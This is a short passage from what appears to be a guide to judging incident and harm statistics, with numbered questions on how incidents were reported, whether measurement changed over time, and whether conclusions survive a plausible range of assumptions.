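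3. How did incidents get into the data? The reader should look for who had to notice the harm, who chose to report it, and whether severe cases were more or less likely to be included. If the figure comes from company tests instead, the equivalent question is how the company chose the test cases.

4. Did reporting or measurement change? New laws, press attention, company searches and new grading methods can all do this. For a trend, the reversal test shows how large a change would be enough to overturn it.

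5. Does the conclusion hold across a plausible range of assumptions? The range should include changes in the most doubtful input, not just random error. If the plausible values for a total span more than a factor of 100, Mengesha and colleagues give no estimate, and treat that as a finding in its own right.
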